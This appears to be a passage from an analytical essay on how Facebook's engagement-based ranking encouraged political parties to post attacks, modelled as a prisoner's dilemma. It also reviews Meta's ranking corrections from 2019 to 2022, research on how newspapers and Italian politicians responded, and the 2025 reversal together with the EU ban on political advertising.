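A party doesn't need to know Facebook's formula to adapt to it. Its social media team might publish a dozen posts in a week and check how many comments and shares each one got. If the two that mocked an opponent got far more than the rest, the team writes more like them the following week. Rivals can see the same public counts and copy whatever works. After a few months, all of the parties may be posting much more of what the ranking favours, even if nobody in any of them has heard of "meaningful social interactions". This is strategic adaptation, which means changing what one produces to score better under a known or guessed rule.

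The ranking also exaggerates the evidence the team learns from. A post that draws early comments reaches more people, some of whom also comment, so a small difference in how followers respond can become a large difference in the final counts. The team may conclude that its followers strongly prefer attacks when the preference is only slight.

Publishers learned in the same way. Hagey and Horwitz report that when Jonah Peretti complained to Facebook in autumn 2018, he relied on BuzzFeed's own figures and on how other publishers' posts were doing. BuzzFeed's controversial list about white people got 13,000 shares, while its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had built its business on content that spread on Facebook, so it probably noticed the change sooner than most. Peretti thought the ranking also favoured "fad/junky science", "extremely disturbing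 news" and gross images. Parties have little reason to post gross images, but they already attack their opponents as part of their work.

### Why parties that dislike attacks still attack

A party can complain about attack politics while practising it without being hypocritical, and an invented game shows why. Two parties each choose between a positive campaign and an attacking one. The table shows how many thousands of people one party's typical post reaches. The game is symmetrical, so the same table applies to the rival.

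| | Rival stays positive | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Party stays positive** | 50 | 30 |
| **Party attacks** | 60 | 40 |

If the rival stays positive, attacking raises the party's reach from 50 to 60. If the rival attacks, attacking raises it from 30 to 40. Each party therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 40, although each would have had 50 if both had stayed positive. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Spanish parties' admission that "you use what works" is what we would expect in such a game.

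The loss from 50 to 40 assumes that people tire of the quarrel and scroll past. If the audience for politics were fixed, two attacking parties would be back at 50 each, but with nastier posts. Two parties that expect to face each other for years might keep a truce. A truce is much harder to keep among six parties, especially if one is a newcomer with no reputation to protect.

A ranking change can end the dilemma if it makes attacking less rewarding than staying positive. Suppose the new rule takes 15 off an attacker's reach. Attacking then gets 45 against a positive rival, where staying positive gets 50, and 25 against an attacking rival, where staying positive gets 30. Any penalty above 10 has the same effect. But if Facebook halves the reach of all political posts, parties still do better by attacking, by 30 to 25 against a positive rival and 20 to 15 against an attacking one.

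The model leaves out a lot. Parties often have different voters, so an attack by the left-wing Razem on the far-right Confederation may not reduce Confederation's reach, and may even increase it by giving Confederation something to answer. Attacks can also lose votes, and a party that cared only about votes might accept a smaller audience to avoid a backlash. Reach doesn't reliably turn into votes either. Despite its large following, Confederation won only 7% of the vote in 2019, according to Stars and Stripes. These are good reasons to doubt that every party will end up attacking. However, a social media team whose bosses judge it by its engagement figures may attack even when the party would be better off if it didn't.

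### Goodhart's law and what tests on users miss

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Facebook valued comments highly because of 2017 research on the posts people were writing at the time. Once publishers and parties wrote posts to draw comments, a comment became weaker evidence that anyone had found the exchange meaningful. Peretti wrote that "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions."

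The formula counted insults as meaningful from its first day, so adaptation was only part of the problem, but it increased the supply of posts that attracted insults. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, seemed to regard such adaptation as unavoidable. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," he told Hagey and Horwitz, adding that the company had a team to track down such cases.

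Platforms usually test a ranking change by giving it to a random sample of users for a few weeks and comparing them with everyone else. This can show how people respond to existing posts, but it's poorly suited to showing what parties will post next. Suppose 1% of a party's followers are in the test, and the new ranking doubles the reach of attacks among them. An attack's total reach then rises by about 1%, too little for the party's team to notice, but it doubles when Facebook launches the change for everyone.

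Running the test for longer would not solve this. Even if the party noticed and became harsher, it would publish the same posts to followers inside and outside the test, so comparing the two groups could miss the change. To detect it, Facebook would have to change the ranking for a whole country, or at least most of a party's followers, and then examine what the party posted.

Academic experiments have the same limitation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises four experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. These reduced reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or brought back a chronological feed. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

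Two later experiments did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day study of 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. A browser extension then raised or lowered posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the treated users' feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder, each compared with a control group.

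Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reputable outlets. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party compared with one's own) by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The rankings had no significant effect on support for political violence.

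It is unclear why these experiments found effects when the 2020 ones did not. Part of the reason is probably that the 2020 experiments mostly changed where posts came from and their order, whereas Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile posts. But in the later experiment, adding news worked about as well as moving insults down. An experiment could also miss an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations.

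None of these experiments changed what a party had to gain by attacking. Even if all 9,386 participants had followed the same party's page, and that page had a million followers, more than 99% of its audience would still have been under the old ranking. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how politicians and journalists would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, and they think this response could matter more than the effects they measured. The null results from 2020 therefore don't refute the European parties' complaint, which was about posts rather than voters' attitudes.

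### Facebook's corrections from 2019 to 2022

According to Stars and Stripes, Facebook employees suggested rethinking "current incentive structures", among other fixes, in connection with the April 2019 report on European parties. They compared outrage to fast food, which keeps customers coming back for a while but does more harm than good in the long run.

In the same month, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. The main argument was that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook had time to catch them. The proposal would also have reduced the reward for posts designed to spread far beyond a party's own followers, such as those the Spanish parties described.

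Several employees suggested giving less weight to the "angry" reaction so that negative posts would spread widely less often. Facebook lowered the weight in steps, reaching zero by 1 October 2020. The correction was modest because an attack post could still earn most of its points from comments. A year later, Confederation's social media team had not noticed much impact.

The more ambitious proposals concerned downstream MSI, the boost for posts likely to do well as people reshared them. Early tests showed that reducing the boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. In an April 2020 memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but set a condition: "We wouldn't launch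 if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Under this condition, Facebook judged proposed corrections to MSI by their effect on MSI itself. If provocative posts gather a lot of comments, showing fewer of them will tend to lower total MSI, so the most effective fixes are the most likely to fail the test.

Zuckerberg's worry about engagement was realistic. In an experiment reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts and comments from some of their 742 participants for six weeks. Those people spent 9% less time on Facebook, and what they wrote there became 30% less toxic. But Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement on X, and the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested cut Facebook use by only about 20 seconds a day. A less hostile feed probably reduces engagement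 on Facebook, though perhaps not by much.

By 2021 the company was willing to partly accept that drawback for political content. Backstrom explained that the downsides of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects now outweighed the benefits. The change also followed heavy criticism of Facebook's role in the run-up to the attack on the US Capitol that January. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States that would show some users less political content. In August the company extended the tests to Spain, Sweden, Ireland and Costa Rica. It also began giving less weight to the likelihood that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more to the likelihood of negative feedback. Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, applied the reduced weight on comments and shares worldwide on 19 July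 2022.

Meta had also tried demoting all "sensitive" topics more strongly, according to The Washington Times (2023), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report about internal documents. Views of news publishers such as CNN and Fox News fell, users complained more about misinformation, and an internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion would come at a "high and inefficient cost".

In the two-party game, giving less weight to comments reduces the advantage of attacking. Showing less political content shrinks every party's audience but doesn't change that advantage. Meta's policy did both, and the company published no systematic data on how the policy affected politicians' reach.

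### What changed after the corrections

The most direct evidence that producers respond when Facebook changes its ranking comes from American newspapers. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in 11 newspapers just before and just after the July 2022 announcement. Shen measured political slant by how much more often one party than the other used a headline's phrases in Congress, and sentiment with a language model.

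Before the announcement, the gap between the print and online versions of a headline was about 0.71 points wider for each extra point of slant in the print version. In the three weeks afterwards, the figure fell to 0.41. Average views of the papers' Facebook posts dropped by about 27%, while engagement per view and the number of posts stayed roughly the same. Shen concludes that editors had less reason to rewrite headlines for Facebook once they could expect a smaller audience for political stories there.

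The gap can shrink without headlines becoming more moderate. In Shen's alternative calculations, stories with a partisan print headline became more partisan online after the announcement, relative to stories with a neutral one. The newspapers seem to have edited less in both directions. The slant measure is also rough. It scored the New York Times headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly left-leaning, but scored an almost identical print version with the phrase "Dismantling the Care Act" as neutral.

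Giving less weight to comments and shares did not change the difference in sentiment between print and online headlines within three weeks. This is the more relevant result for the parties' complaint, because negative tone is closer to sentiment than to political slant. Newspapers might need longer than that to change their tone, and they don't have opponents to attack in the way parties do.

There are good figures on European politicians' reach and how often they posted, but not on their tone. In *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, Giglietto (2026) used Meta's view counts to study 2.5 million posts by Italian politicians and fringe pages between 2021 and 2025. Members of parliament elected in both 2018 and 2022 averaged about 53,000 views per post before the policy. This fell to 26,000 from September 2021, ten months before Meta announced the worldwide change, and to 15,000 from January 2023, a total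 drop of 72%. The January drop came soon after an Italian election, so fading public interest may explain part of it.

These members of parliament also posted 26% less in the period from January 2023. The fringe pages, which did not belong to parties and mostly spread distrust of institutions and vaccines, published 62% more posts. Their views per post fell by 24%, but their total weekly views rose by 14%. A policy meant to make politics less prominent had helped them overtake each of the three groups of politicians in the study in combined audience. This looks like a strategy of posting more to make up for lost reach, although Giglietto leaves open whether it was deliberate.

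News organisations responded differently. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that reactions to posts by 40 American outlets fell by 78% over those years, but the outlets did not post less. Evidently, not everyone responds to losing reach in the same way. A member of parliament can campaign elsewhere, while a fringe page may have no other audience.

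### Europe since 2025

Meta reversed its policy in January 2025. Its current rules, in *Our Approach to Political Content* (last updated in September 2025), treat political posts more like other posts and allow Facebook to recommend them to people who don't follow the account. Users can choose to see less political content. The rules contain no exception for Europe, and Italian data confirm that the reversal took effect in at least one EU country. Giglietto found that views of re-elected members' posts began to recover in March 2025 and rose to about 35,000, or 65% of the original level.

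Comments recovered much more strongly than views after the reversal. The average post by these politicians drew 370 comments, up from 227 before the policy began, despite getting far fewer views. The posts may have become more provocative, or Facebook may now show them mainly to people who are keen to argue. Meta does not state how heavily it now weights comments and shares when ranking political posts, so parties will have to work it out from their own figures, as they did in 2018.

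Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, so parties there can no longer pay to make up for reach they lose in the ranking. Meta blamed the "unworkable requirements" of a new EU regulation on political advertising. Candidates can still post for free, according to Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). In the two-party game, advertising would let a positive party buy back some of the reach it loses to an attacking rival. Without advertising, the party's reach depends more on which posts the ranking favours.

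Campaigners in three German states holding parliamentary elections in September 2026 described the effects of the advertising ban to Ingo Dachwitz of the news site Netzpolitik. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* ("How Google and Meta are changing the current election campaigns"), Dachwitz (2026) argues that algorithms have become more important since the ban and that they reward populism. Some campaigners missed advertisements as a way to reach people outside their own "bubble". Netzpolitik did not approach the far-right AfD, so its account leaves out a party that might have welcomed the ban.

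The parties that did answer had moved much of their advertising money from the platforms to events, regional newspapers and better material of their own. They also returned to street campaigning. In Saxony-Anhalt, the political communication analyst Martin Fuchs counted 40,000 more election posters than at the previous election. New parties account for only part of the increase.
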